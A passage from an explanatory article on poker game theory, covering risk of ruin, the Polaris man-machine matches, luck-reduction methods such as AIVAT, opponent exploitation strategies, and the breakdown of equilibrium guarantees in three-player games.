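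The threshold is a convention that assumes ordinary dealing. The luck-reducing method in the Polaris matches, described below, lowers the standard deviation to about 1.8 bb per deal. If that figure held here, an opponent could detect a flaw of 0.986 mbb/g after about nine million deals, well within a lifetime, though the best-response calculation finds it in days.

### Breaking even can still mean going broke

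The guarantee concerns the average result, and a player with a limited bankroll can go broke long before their results approach that average. What is the chance that a player with 1,000 bb ($10,000 at $10/$20) goes broke within 100,000 hands against an equally good opponent who never runs out of money?

The standard deviation of the total after 100,000 hands is 1,581 bb, so a player who could keep playing on credit would finish at least 1,000 bb down about 26% of the time. But many of those who reach −1,000 bb would later recover, and they are broke too. The *reflection principle* counts them. Take every run of results that touches −1,000 bb at some point. From there, with no edge, each possible continuation is as likely as its mirror image, so half of these runs finish below −1,000 and half above. The chance of touching that level is therefore twice the chance of finishing below it:

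2 × 26% ≈ 53%.

So a break-even player with 1,000 bb goes broke about half the time. The table shows the same calculation for other bankrolls.

| Bankroll | Broke within 10,000 hands | Within 100,000 hands | Within 1,000,000 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 bb | 32% | 75% | 92% |
| 1,000 bb | 5% | 53% | 84% |
| 2,000 bb | almost 0 | 21% | 69% |
| 3,000 bb | almost 0 | 6% | 55% |

This is consistent with the guarantee because the overall average is still zero. The players who go broke lose 1,000 bb each, and those who survive 100,000 hands are ahead by about 1,100 bb on average. The guarantee also determines the chance of ruin when two equally skilled players continue until one has everything. If one starts with 1,000 bb and the other with 9,000, the first player either loses 1,000 bb or wins 9,000, and breaking even on average means winning one time in ten.

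If a player wins m bb per hand on average, has a bankroll of B bb and never stops playing, the chance of going broke is approximately e^(−2mB/25), where 25 is the square of the standard deviation. With 1,000 bb and an edge of 50 mbb/g (0.05 bb per hand), that is about 2%. With an edge of 22 mbb/g it is 17%, and with no edge it is 100%. A player who relies on the equilibrium strategy against strong opponents therefore needs a far larger bankroll, or lower stakes, than one who plays weak opponents.

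### Duplicate dealing and the Polaris matches

In *duplicate poker*, two teams play the same cards twice with the seats reversed. One human plays the program in one room while a teammate plays a second copy of it in another. Each human gets the cards that the program holds in the other room, and the shared cards are the same, so neither team gets better cards overall.

Johanson reports that between strong players, duplicate dealing cuts the standard deviation of the average of the two results on each deal to about 1.8 bb. For the average of two unrelated hands, it would be about 3.5 bb. Duplicate dealing therefore gives the same precision with roughly a quarter as many hands. Some luck remains, because one player may fold a hand that the player with the same cards in the other room goes on to win with.

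The Alberta group used this format when Polaris played professionals in 2007 and 2008. Each match had 500 deals, or 1,000 hands, and a combined lead of 25 bb or less counted as a draw. In 2007, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami played four matches at $10/$20. In 2008, seven professionals from a poker coaching site played six matches with blinds of $500 and $1,000. They included Hawrilenko, whom other professionals widely considered the best in the world at this game.

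The table shows the scores in the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* and *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition*, converted to big blinds, from the humans' perspective.

| Match | Results of the two humans (bb) | Combined (bb) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, first | Eslami +39.5, Laak −46.5 | −7 | draw |
| 2007, second | Eslami −249.5, Laak +157 | −92.5 | Polaris |
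| 2007, third | Eslami −63.5, Laak +145.5 | +82 | humans |
| 2007, fourth | Eslami +46, Laak +11 | +57 | humans |
| 2008, remote 1 | Hawrilenko +199.5, Palansky −174 | +25.5 | humans |
| 2008, remote 2 | Grudzien −2, Hendon −118 | −120 | Polaris |
| 2008, live 1 | Grudzien −42, Hendon +37 | −5 | draw |
| 2008, live 2 | McRoberts +89.5, Acosta −39.5 | +50 | humans |
| 2008, live 3 | Newhouse +251.5, Palansky −307.5 | −56 | Polaris |
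| 2008, live 4 | Hawrilenko −60.5, Palansky −29 | −89.5 | Polaris |

The third live match shows the effect of duplicate dealing. In an ordinary match, Newhouse would have looked very strong for winning 251.5 bb, and Palansky very weak for losing 307.5 bb. But the cards had heavily favored Newhouse and the copy of Polaris that faced Palansky, as Harris (2008) explains in *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch*. Polaris won the match by 56 bb because it lost less with the bad cards than Palansky did.

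The humans won the 2007 event by two matches to one, with one draw, and finished 39.5 bb ahead. Over 3,990 hands that is about 10 mbb/g, with a 95% margin of error of about 79. The University of Alberta organizers pointed out that one or two hands could account for the difference. Polaris won in 2008 by three matches to two, with one draw, and finished 195 bb ahead. Over 6,000 hands that is about 32 mbb/g, with a margin of error of about 64. Two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart about a third of the time.

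No single match result in either year was statistically significant. The standard deviation of a match's combined score is about 80 bb, more than three times the 25 bb needed to win, so two equally good sides would still produce a winner in about three matches in four. The humans won the first remote match of 2008 by half a big blind more than the margin for a draw.

Polaris's win also shows how hard it is to find a weakness during play. The exploitability of 235 mbb/g given for Polaris 2008 is that of its equilibrium component, one of five strategies it switched between. If it had played that component throughout, a best response would have won about 1,400 bb on average over the 6,000 hands. Seven specialists lost 195 bb to Polaris, even though they could compare notes between the live matches.

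### Taking the luck out afterward

Johanson later reanalyzed both events with a method that uses Polaris's known strategy. It averages the result over all the hands with which Polaris could have played the same way, instead of counting only the cards it held. Combined with an older adjustment for the luck of the cards, this method reduced the standard deviation to between 0.56 and 0.77 bb per duplicate deal.

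The adjusted results favor Polaris in all four 2007 matches, three of them significantly. Polaris's adjusted win rate averaged about 51 mbb/g, with a margin of error of about 27, so the humans probably won that event by luck. For 2008, the adjusted results favor Polaris in four of the five matches that Johanson could analyze, three of them significantly. Johanson could not analyze the remaining match because a technical error had lost the record of which strategy Polaris used. Johanson helped build Polaris, but the method has no built-in bias toward either side.

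Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, developed this idea into a technique that researchers now use widely. After each chance event, the program estimates how much the event helped or hurt a player and subtracts that amount from the player's result. The expected adjustment over all possible cards is zero, so a poor estimate removes less luck but does not shift the average.

In the miniature hand with the jack, queen and king, the bettor averages 5/3 of a chip with a king and −1 with a jack when both players use the equilibrium strategy, for an overall average of 1/3. Being dealt a king is therefore 4/3 of a chip of good luck, and being dealt a jack is 4/3 of a chip of bad luck. Subtracting 4/3 from every result with a king and adding 4/3 to every result with a jack leaves the average at 1/3. It also reduces the standard deviation from 1.49 chips to 0.67, so the players need only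 a fifth as many hands for the same precision.

AIVAT also removes the luck in a player's own random choices, provided that player's complete strategy is known. In no-limit hold'em, where pots vary much more in size, Burch and colleagues found that it cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) illustrates why that matters with the first match between a no-limit program, Claudico, and professionals. Claudico lost by over 90 mbb per hand across 80,000 hands, yet the result was still on the edge of significance. In the limit game, the margin of error for that many hands would be about 35 mbb per hand.

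*PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at no-limit hold'em, estimates that 5,000 hands with AIVAT are as informative as about 150,000 without it. A "luck-adjusted" win rate can therefore be based on far fewer hands than one calculated from raw winnings. Two people playing each other at home can't supply the complete strategy that AIVAT needs, so their most practical ways to reduce the effect of luck are to play duplicate deals with teammates and to play many more hands.

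## What equilibrium play wins from weaker opponents, and when to deviate

Most of the older programs that lost 8 to 27 mbb/g to Cepheus would have lost more than 100 mbb/g to a best response. An equilibrium player thus wins only part of what a weak opponent could lose, and sometimes none of it, depending on which errors the opponent makes.

### Errors that cost the opponent and errors that don't

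An equilibrium strategy earns exactly the game value against any strategy that is a best response to it. It earns more only if the opponent sometimes takes an action that no best response would include, so an opponent who chooses between equally good actions with the wrong frequencies loses nothing by doing so.

In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy is a best response to the equilibrium, so an equilibrium player only ties on average, even against someone who always plays rock. Poker is different because some actions lose chips against equilibrium play, such as folding a king in Kuhn poker. Brown and Sandholm point out that in complex games it may be hard even to work out how to tie with an equilibrium player.

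Even in poker, many serious errors lose nothing on average against equilibrium play. Caen and colleagues built twelve flawed opponents for Leduc hold'em, a six-card research game, by changing the equilibrium frequencies only where the equilibrium mixes actions. The most extreme opponent raised so often that a best response would win 1.26 bb per hand from it. Equilibrium play averaged 0.018 bb per hand against that opponent and between −0.047 and +0.041 against all twelve. In theory it averages zero against each of them, because they used only actions that are best responses to the equilibrium.

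Ferguson and Ferguson reserve *mistake* for errors that at least one equilibrium strategy profits from. They call a strategy *admissible* if no other strategy does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Two equilibrium strategies can have the same guarantee even though only one is admissible, and a player should never choose the inadmissible one.

An example is Borel's game with a pot-sized bet, in which the first player can bluff with any half of the hands below 1/2, and the second player should call with hands above 1/2. The table shows the first player's average result when the second player calls correctly, too often and too rarely.

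| First player bluffs with | Second player calls above 0.5 | Calls above 0.4 | Calls above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hands from 1/4 to 1/2 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| hands below 1/4 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.22 |

When the second player calls too often, the first player's strong hands win more and the bluffs lose more. These effects cancel exactly if the bluffs are the worst hands, but bluffs with hands just below 1/2 beat some of the extra calling hands, so the first player profits. Bluffing with the best of the weak hands is therefore the only admissible equilibrium strategy for the first player.

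Kuhn poker has no such single best choice. The first player's equilibrium strategies differ in the probability a of betting the jack, and they profit from different mistakes. All of them are admissible, because any strategy that never did worse than one of them would have at least the same guarantee and so would belong to the same family. The first player can still choose the one that suits the opponent without weakening the guarantee, such as a = 1/3 against someone who calls bets with the jack.

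### Cepheus against its visitors

Starting in 2015, visitors to the Cepheus website could pick a username and play matches of 100 hands. Over two years, 39,564 usernames played 3,564,094 hands, and Cepheus won 169.9 ± 5.2 mbb/g, or about $1.70 a hand at $10/$20. But only 7,878 of the players finished a match, so the figure mostly reflects play against casual visitors.

Bowling and colleagues wanted separate figures for stronger and weaker players. Sorting people by their results and then reporting those same results would have exaggerated the differences, because the top players would have ranked there partly by luck. Players who quit when losing and continue when winning would have added another bias.

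The researchers kept the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, a total of 1,765,656 hands. They divided each player's hands into blocks of four, then put two hands from each block, one from each seat, into a ranking set and the other two into a test set. They sorted the players into five equal groups by their results in the ranking hands and calculated each group's losses from its test hands alone. Good luck in the ranking hands could move a player into a higher group but could not improve that group's test result.

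| Group, by ranking hands | Cepheus's win rate in the test hands (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | 225 |
| Second | 195 |
| Third | 119 |
| Fourth | 106 |
| Strongest fifth | 87 |

The method removes luck from the test results but not from the sorting of players into groups. The average player had about 1,075 ranking hands, and over that many hands luck typically shifts a win rate by about 150 mbb/g. That is more than the gap between the top and bottom groups, so each group must contain many misplaced players. The strongest fifth by true skill probably lost less than 87 mbb/g, and the weakest fifth more than 225. The gap between 106 and 87 could also be chance, since each group's figure has a margin of error of about 23 if the hands were spread evenly.

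Even 87 mbb/g is more than Cepheus won from any of the older programs, and well above the 50 mbb/g that professionals hope to win from weaker players. So regular players make costly mistakes against a strategy that doesn't try to exploit them.

The experiment provides little evidence about experts, because anyone could choose a username and the results do not identify professionals. The seven specialists who played the program Polaris in 2008 finished close to even, and Cepheus beats that same program by only 22 mbb/g. This suggests that a specialist would lose tens of mbb/g to Cepheus rather than hundreds, although a win rate against one opponent doesn't reliably predict the win rate against another.

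### An opponent who never bluffs

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker plays the equilibrium strategy except for never bluffing with the jack. The first player's equilibrium strategy still loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, because bluffing too seldom is one of the errors that cost nothing against it.

The best response, as shown earlier, folds every queen to a bet and makes the losing seat a winning one. If the first player also bets every king and checks every jack, that player averages −1 with the jack, 0 with the queen and 7/6 with the king, or +1/18 overall.

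But this strategy is easy to beat, because the first player bets only with a king and always folds a jack or queen if the second player bets after the check. A second player who notices can bet after every check and fold to every bet without a king. The first player then wins one chip with the king and loses one with each of the other cards, an average loss of 1/3 of a chip per hand.

The table compares this strategy with some less extreme ones.

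| First player's strategy | Average against the player who never bluffs | Average against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| Bet K, check J, fold Q to a bet | +1/18 | −1/3 |
| Bet K and a third of the jacks, fold Q to a bet | +1/18 | −5/18 |
| Bet K and a third of the jacks, call with one queen in three | 0 | −1/6 |

Betting a third of the time with a jack improves the worst case without reducing winnings against an opponent who never bluffs. Reducing the risk further means winning less from this opponent. Starting from the equilibrium with a = 1/3, in which the player calls with a queen two-thirds of the time, every 1/18 of a chip gained against this opponent lowers the guarantee by 1/9 of a chip.

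Folding every queen instead of playing that equilibrium helps the first player only if the second player bluffs with less than a third of the jacks. If the second player bluffs with a fraction x of the jacks, folding every queen changes the first player's average by (1 − 3x)/9, which is a gain of 1/9 if x = 0 and a loss of 2/9 if x = 1. A first player who thinks the opponent either never bluffs or always bluffs should fold the queens only if the chance that the opponent never bluffs is more than two in three.

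Becoming that sure takes many hands. A first player who checks a queen should face a bet half the time if the opponent never bluffs, and two thirds of the time if the opponent bluffs correctly. Telling these rates apart takes about 35 such hands. The first player holds a queen in one hand in three, and a player has that seat in every second hand, so collecting them takes roughly 200 hands, even though the game has only three cards.

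*AlphaExploitem*, the 2026 paper with exact Kuhn poker results, includes a "nit" who bets and calls only with the king. Averaged over both seats, a best response wins 0.25 of a chip per hand from this player, and equilibrium play wins zero. A player who always checks and always folds to a bet makes mistakes that lose chips to equilibrium play, but only 0.144 of a chip per hand, compared with a whole chip per hand against a best response.

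### Restricted Nash responses

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) looked for a compromise between equilibrium play and a best response in heads-up limit hold'em. They first measured how badly a best response does against opponents it wasn't designed to beat.

Researchers observed each of seven programs for about five million hands, built a model of its play in a simplified game, and computed a best response to the model. Each best response beat its target, some by large margins. The one aimed at A60, a failed experimental program, won 2,170 mbb/g from it. But A60 beat all six of the best responses aimed at the other programs, even though it lost to an approximate equilibrium strategy by 93 mbb/g.

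Their alternative, the *restricted Nash response*, is an equilibrium of a modified game. In each hand, the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play anything, and the player doesn't know which case applies. The resulting strategy exploits the model while limiting what a free opponent can win. With p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability wins more against the model.

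Kuhn poker shows why this works. Suppose the model never bluffs with the jack. If p is below 2/3, the free opponent can bluff often enough to bring the overall rate up to one third, so equilibrium play is still a solution. If p is above 2/3, the overall rate stays below one third even if the free opponent always bluffs, and the solution is to fold every queen. This is the same threshold as before. Hold'em has a vast number of such thresholds, so raising p adds deviations gradually.

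The researchers chose p for each target so that the response's exploitability was about 100 mbb/g. The table gives results against three of the targets and the average against the seven other programs in the test.

| Target | Strategy | Win rate against the target (mbb/g) | Average against the other seven (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | approximate equilibrium | 93 | +51 |
| | restricted Nash response | 582 | +7 |
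| | best response | 2,170 | −472 |
| A80 | approximate equilibrium | 41 | +58 |
| | restricted Nash response | 293 | +11 |
| | best response | 1,048 | −318 |
| PsOpti4 | approximate equilibrium | 36 | +59 |
| | restricted Nash response | 85 | +37 |
| | best response | 137 | −167 |

These figures show how confident a player must be about the opponent's identity before deviating from equilibrium. The restricted response to A60 wins 489 mbb/g more than equilibrium play against A60 and about 44 less against the others, so it is the better choice if the chance of facing A60 is more than about one in twelve. For PsOpti4, a much stronger program, the chance has to be nearly one in three.

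Small errors in the model also reduce the winnings of restricted responses less. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long their computations had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 mbb/g from S1239, while the best response to S1239 itself won 106. With restricted responses, the corresponding figures were 105 and 111.

In another test, a program switched between four counter-strategies according to how well each was doing in a 1,000-hand match. It faced two competition programs that none of the counter-strategies targeted. It won more than the approximate equilibrium did when the counter-strategies were restricted responses, but performed poorly when they were best responses.

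The 100 mbb/g limit applied only in the simplified game. In the real game, the counter-strategies' worst-case losses were probably well above it, as they were for the Alberta group's other programs of that time.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response weakens the guarantee from the first hand, and for some years researchers believed that any attempt at exploitation had to weaken it. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm described a program that starts from a precomputed equilibrium, updates its model of the opponent as it observes their actions, and plays a best response to that model. The program had no guaranteed limit on its losses, and they conjectured that exploitation without such a risk was impossible.

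Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) disproved their own conjecture in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*. Their method treats an opponent's mistakes as credit. Jeary and Turrini (2023) describe the procedure in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

1. The player starts with a credit of zero and plays an equilibrium strategy.
2. After each hand, the player looks at the opponent's cards and actions and calculates the least that such play must have cost on average, supposing that the opponent would have replied perfectly in every other situation. That amount, called a *gift*, is added to the credit.
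3. Before each hand, the player calculates the exploitability of the best response to the current model of the opponent. If the credit covers it, the player uses the best response for that hand. Otherwise the player stays with the equilibrium.
4. After a hand of exploitation, the player updates the credit in the same way, and it can now fall.

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker uses the equilibrium with a = 1/3, checks, and sees the second player check back a king. This error loses the second player an average of 1/9 of a chip per hand, so the first player's credit rises by 1/9. After two such errors the credit is 2/9, which equals the most that folding every queen for one hand can lose relative to the game value. The first player can then fold every queen for one hand without risking more than the credit.

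The credit has to measure the opponent's mistakes rather than chips won. A player who deviated to exploit the opponent whenever they were ahead would often do so only because they had been dealt good cards. Against a perfect opponent, that player would break even on average while behind and lose on average while ahead, and so lose overall.

A player who keeps the break-even guarantee can't exploit an opponent whose errors lose nothing against equilibrium play. The nit from *AlphaExploitem* never gives a gift, so the credit stays at zero and the player wins none of the 0.25 of a chip available from exploiting it.

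The accounting is also conservative once exploitation begins. Suppose the second player never bluffs and the first player has enough credit to fold every queen. When the first player sees the second player check a jack behind a queen, the credit rises by 1/9, because a perfect opponent would have bluffed. That deal occurs in one hand in six. Every other deal is consistent with a perfect reply, so the credit falls by 2/9. The deviation earns 1/9 of a chip per hand more than equilibrium play, but the credit falls by an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand, so the first player soon has to stop deviating and wait for more gifts.

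In Ganzfried and Sandholm's Kuhn poker experiments, safe exploitation earned significantly more than switching between equilibrium strategies to suit the opponent. It also earned more than a plain best response when the opponents were strong and changed their play.

The original method needs an exact equilibrium, which nobody has for hold'em. Jeary and Turrini replaced the game value with the worst-case result of the player's starting strategy. A player who started from Cepheus's strategy would then still be guaranteed to lose no more than 0.986 mbb/g. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a similar standard, which requires only that the adapted strategy be no more exploitable than the starting one.

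Computation is the main obstacle in the full limit game. Whenever the model changes, the procedure must calculate the exploitability of a new counter-strategy, which takes a single processor 76 days. Jeary and Turrini tested their versions on simplified forms of poker.

### What folded hands hide

A player needs data to model an opponent, but in poker the most useful data is hidden. Guo (2026) shows in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* that showdowns can mislead a player however many there are. An opponent facing a last bet reveals their cards only by calling, so a player who estimates from showdowns how often the opponent folds a particular hand will always get zero.

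A player can see how often an opponent folds, but that rate alone isn't enough to decide whether to deviate from equilibrium. Suppose an opponent has a strong or a weak hand equally often and folds to half of all bets. A bet with a medium hand loses every time it is called if the opponent folds every weak hand, but wins half the time it is called if the opponent folds half of the hands of each kind.

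A player can work out which hands an opponent folded by subtraction. The deck determines how often the opponent should hold each hand. If the player takes a line that reveals every unfolded hand at showdown, the missing hands must be the folded ones. An opponent who should have held a certain hand 100 times and showed it 60 times folded it about 40 times.

Reaching those showdowns may mean calling with hands that should fold, which loses chips. Guo therefore limits the search to strategies whose worst case stays within a chosen distance of the equilibrium guarantee, and calculates how often such strategies can reveal the information. In a test with a million hands against an opponent who folded too often on the river, the gain the player could be confident of was 43% larger with this method than with public actions alone. The method assumes the opponent doesn't change strategy while the player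 collects data.

### Programs that learn to exploit

Two projects from 2026 trained neural networks to recognize an opponent's habits during a match. Both used small poker games, where researchers can calculate exactly how much a best response would win.

The program in *AlphaExploitem* has separate components for the current hand and for the history of earlier hands against the same opponent. The history component is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It summarizes each past hand, then looks for patterns across the summaries. The program trained against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider selection of its past versions, and scripted weak players such as a "maniac" who nearly always raises.

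The table gives average winnings in chips per hand, with a one-chip ante, against scripted players from the training set and against new ones. The "without history" column gives results for the same trained program with its record of earlier hands blanked out.

| Game | Opponents | Equilibrium | Program without history | Program with history | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | from training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
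| Kuhn poker | new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc hold'em | from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc hold'em | new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

The program won more than twice as much as equilibrium play in all four tests, and its record of past hands accounted for most of the difference. But nearly all the opponents played the same way throughout, and the program has no worst-case guarantee. In Leduc hold'em it lost slightly to an equilibrium strategy.

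*StratFormer*, the program by Caen and colleagues, first learned to predict opponents' actions while playing an equilibrium strategy. It then learned to shift toward a best response, moving further against more exploitable opponents. Against twelve new opponents in Leduc hold'em, it won an average of 0.106 bb per hand more than equilibrium play. Most of that gain came from the wild raiser described earlier, against whom it gained 0.821 bb per hand.

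It did 0.171 bb per hand worse than equilibrium play against an opponent who called too often, apparently because it bluffed a player who seldom folded. Against an equilibrium opponent, it did 0.05 bb per hand worse.

Neither approach transfers easily to hold'em. Caen and colleagues trained against exact best responses, which take too much computation to find repeatedly in large games, and *AlphaExploitem* relies on scripted weak players that would be harder to write for a bigger game.

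### Equilibrium play as the default

Brown and Sandholm argue for equilibrium play by pointing out that every program that had surpassed humans at a two-player zero-sum game by 2019 had tried to approximate an equilibrium instead of looking for weaknesses in its opponent. They add that a player who deviates becomes exploitable, because the opponent can change strategy too, and that outside small games the known methods of exploitation needed too many hands to compete with people. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, also concedes that opponent modeling has had quite limited success so far in games with hidden information.

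The case for deviating is that equilibrium play can win far less from a weak opponent than a strategy built to exploit that opponent. In the 2007 experiments, the approximate equilibrium won 93 mbb/g from a program that lost 2,170 mbb/g to a best response, or about 4% of what was available. Ganzfried objects that equilibrium play ignores everything a player learns about an opponent over repeated hands. Equilibrium play's protection has little value against weak players who don't adapt.

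The disagreement is mostly about how quickly a player can learn an opponent's weaknesses and how quickly the opponent can respond. A few hundred hands against a stranger provide too little data for a detailed model, and Cepheus's visitors lost heavily to a strategy that used no information about them. The case for deviating is stronger when the flaw is large, the opponent adjusts slowly, and the player needs to know only the flaw's direction, as with the bluffing rate in Kuhn poker.

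Jonathan Little, a professional player who writes for *Card Player* magazine, recommends playing a sound strategy and adjusting it slightly for the errors of the average player in the game, until it is fairly certain what a particular opponent does wrong. This adjustment needs no data on the individual opponent, so it can increase winnings from the first hand.

An obvious place to deviate in heads-up limit hold'em is before the flop, where most people fold more hands as the non-dealer than Cepheus does. A dealer who raises with a hand they would otherwise fold risks 1.5 bb more to win the 1.5 bb already in the pot. If the opponent folds more than half the time, raising beats folding with any two cards, even if the dealer gives up whenever the opponent calls or re-raises. A lower folding rate is enough if the dealer's cards sometimes win after a call. The dealer can count the opponent's folds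 without seeing any cards, and can return to the equilibrium strategy if the opponent starts to defend more.

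## Why the guarantee fails with three or more players

A heads-up player who tries to exploit an opponent can always return to the equilibrium strategy and stop losing on average. With three or more players, returning to equilibrium doesn't guarantee this, because an equilibrium strategy can lose on average even when every opponent is also playing an equilibrium strategy and everyone takes each seat equally often.

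### The step that breaks

In the two-player proof, an opponent who leaves the equilibrium can't gain by it, and whatever the opponent gives up goes to the player. Suppose instead that three players are in an equilibrium and average v₁, v₂ and v₃, which add up to zero. If the second player switches to another strategy, that player averages at most v₂, by the definition of equilibrium. Because the game is still zero-sum, the other two together average at least v₁ + v₃.

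When one player in a three-player game switches away from an equilibrium strategy, the other two together gain whatever that player loses, but the equilibrium doesn't determine how they split it. If the second player loses 0.1 big blinds per hand by switching, the third player might gain 0.3 and the first player might lose 0.2, even though the first player kept to the equilibrium strategy.

A Nash equilibrium also ensures only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two opponents who change their strategies together can both profit at the expense of a player who keeps to the equilibrium.

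### The majority game

Ge and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game that von Neumann and Morgenstern used in the 1940s. Three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, nobody wins. Otherwise, the two in the majority win 1/2 each and the third loses 1.

In a game where three players each choose 0 or 1 and a player in the minority loses 1, everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1, because a player who switches alone ends up in the minority. If one player always chooses 0 while the other two always choose 1, that player loses 1 every time, although all three are playing equilibrium strategies. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because strategies taken from different equilibria also form an equilibrium with the same payoffs.

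| Your choice | Both opponents choose 0 | Opponents split | Both opponents choose 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1/2 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | +1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| toss a coin | −1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

Tossing a coin is also an equilibrium strategy if all three players do it, and it has the best worst case in the table. No other mixture has a better worst case, since choosing 0 more often increases the average loss when both opponents choose 1. So the best average result a player can guarantee is a loss of 1/2, even though the rules treat all players alike.

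### When a player can still secure an equal share

In a symmetric zero-sum game, where the rules give nobody an advantage, an equal share means breaking even. Ge and colleagues proved that a player can be sure of breaking even only if all the opponents use the same strategy and that strategy doesn't change too fast for the player to learn it and respond.

If the opponents use different strategies, even a player who knows exactly what they will do may lose. Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024) describe an example in *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker*. In this reversal of the majority game, three players each choose 0 or 1, and the odd one out collects one chip from each of the other two. If one opponent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the third player always matches one of them and loses a chip every round.

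If the opponents share a strategy but can change it at will, every fixed strategy in the majority game is exploitable, because both opponents can choose the number the player favors less. A player therefore has to watch the opponents and adapt.

Under both conditions, a player's best response earns at least an equal share on average. If the player copied the opponents' common strategy, everyone would be using the same strategy in a symmetric game, so each would average zero. The best response does at least as well as copying.

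Equilibrium-style training can produce a losing strategy even against opponents whose strategies are fixed. Ge and colleagues had both opponents in the majority game choose 1 in 51% of rounds. A program that learned from the opponents' play always settled on 1 and won about 0.01 per round. Programs that trained against copies of themselves settled on 0 in roughly half of 100 runs, and lost about 0.01 per round when they did.

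A large pool of poker players comes close to meeting these conditions. If a site seats people at random, playing two strangers is almost the same as facing two copies of the pool's average strategy, and the pool won't adjust to one player. In a three-player game, the gap is provably at most 2/N of the largest possible win, where N is the number of players in the pool. A player can win at most 48 bb in a hand of three-player limit hold'em, so with 10,000 people in the pool the gap is at most about 10 mbb/g. The bound grows quickly with the size of the table. For six players the factor is 32/N and the largest win is 120 bb, so the same pool gives a bound of 384 mbb/g, which is practically useless.

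Even under these conditions, a player secures the equal share by responding well to the pool. Ge and colleagues point out that this response need not be part of any equilibrium.

### Three-player Kuhn poker

The majority game has no cards, but the same kind of trouble also arises in poker. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) found it in the smallest three-player version, in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*. This version adds an ace to the deck of jack, queen and king and otherwise keeps the two-player rules.

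They derived a family of equilibria by hand. In all of them, the first player starts by checking every card. The second player's response ranges from also checking everything to betting every ace and bluffing with a quarter of the jacks and a quarter of the queens. The average results, in chips per hand, are as follows.

| Seat | Second player always checks | Second player bets as much as the family allows |
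|---|---|---|
| First | −1/48 | −1/32 |
| Second | −1/48 | −1/48 |
| Third | +1/24 | +5/96 |

The second player earns the same in both columns, so has no incentive to prefer either. But the second player's choice can move 1/96 of a chip per hand from the first player to the third, which raises the first player's loss by half. The first player can't reduce this loss by changing strategy alone, because both columns are equilibria.

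The ace shows how the money moves. Take the version in which the third player, after two checks, bluffs with half of the queens.

- If the second player bets the ace, the third player folds and loses one chip. The first player calls with half of the kings, losing two chips, and otherwise folds.
- If the second player checks the ace, the third player sometimes bluffs into it with a queen and loses two chips. The first player always loses one.

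The second player wins 13/6 chips on average either way. After a bet, the first player loses 7/6 and the third player loses 1. After a check, those losses are swapped. The bluffs that go with the ace bets return three quarters of the difference to the first player, and the remaining quarter accounts for the 1/96.

Strategies from different equilibria can also fail when combined, as in the majority game. In one part of the family of equilibria, the third player bluffs with jacks, and the second player sometimes calls with a queen to catch those bluffs. In another part, the third player bluffs with queens and never with jacks. If the second player follows the first pattern and the third player follows the second, the second player's calls with a queen never win, because the bettor always has an ace. The second player then loses 1/32 of a chip per hand instead of 1/48.

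Szafron and colleagues identify choices that avoid such accidents. The second player should bluff equally often with jacks and queens, and the third player should never bluff with a jack. Those choices protect a player only if the opponents also play strategies from the same family.

The family may not contain every equilibrium of the game. *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017), which studies a version with fewer decisions, reports three ranges of pot size in which that version has three separate equilibria. It concludes that "GTO" play may matter less than professionals think in games with more than two players.

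### Collusion, open and tacit

In open collusion, two players agree to cooperate, for example by telling each other their cards or sharing their winnings afterward. In a limit game they can also raise back and forth until the cap, so that a third player with a decent hand has to pay the maximum to stay in. Card rooms ban open collusion. Tacit collusion is within the rules because players signal their intentions through their play and no money changes hands outside the game.

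Tacit collusion can be hard to see in three-player Kuhn poker. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl sit in that order, the first seat moves around the table, and Ann and Bob want to help each other. When Ann is second to act, Carl is first and Bob is third, so Ann bets as much as the family of equilibria allows, which moves 1/96 of a chip from Carl to Bob. When Bob is second, Ann is first and Carl is third, so Bob checks everything and moves no chips. Over three hands, Carl loses an average of 1/32 of a chip when first and 1/48 when second, and wins 1/24 when third. His total loss is 1/96 of a chip, or about 0.0035 per hand. Neither Ann nor Bob makes a play that costs them chips, and the play in every hand is an equilibrium.

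Carl takes every seat equally often, which would be enough to break even heads-up, and still loses.

Allied players can take more by leaving equilibrium. In *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game* (1950), Nash and Shapley solved a game in which each player holds either a high or a low card and can make one bet. They also worked out how much the player in each seat can guarantee if the other two join forces. The table gives the results in antes per hand when the bet equals the ante.

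| Seat | Equilibrium result | Guaranteed against an alliance of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.07 | −0.083 |
| Second | −0.05 | −0.057 |
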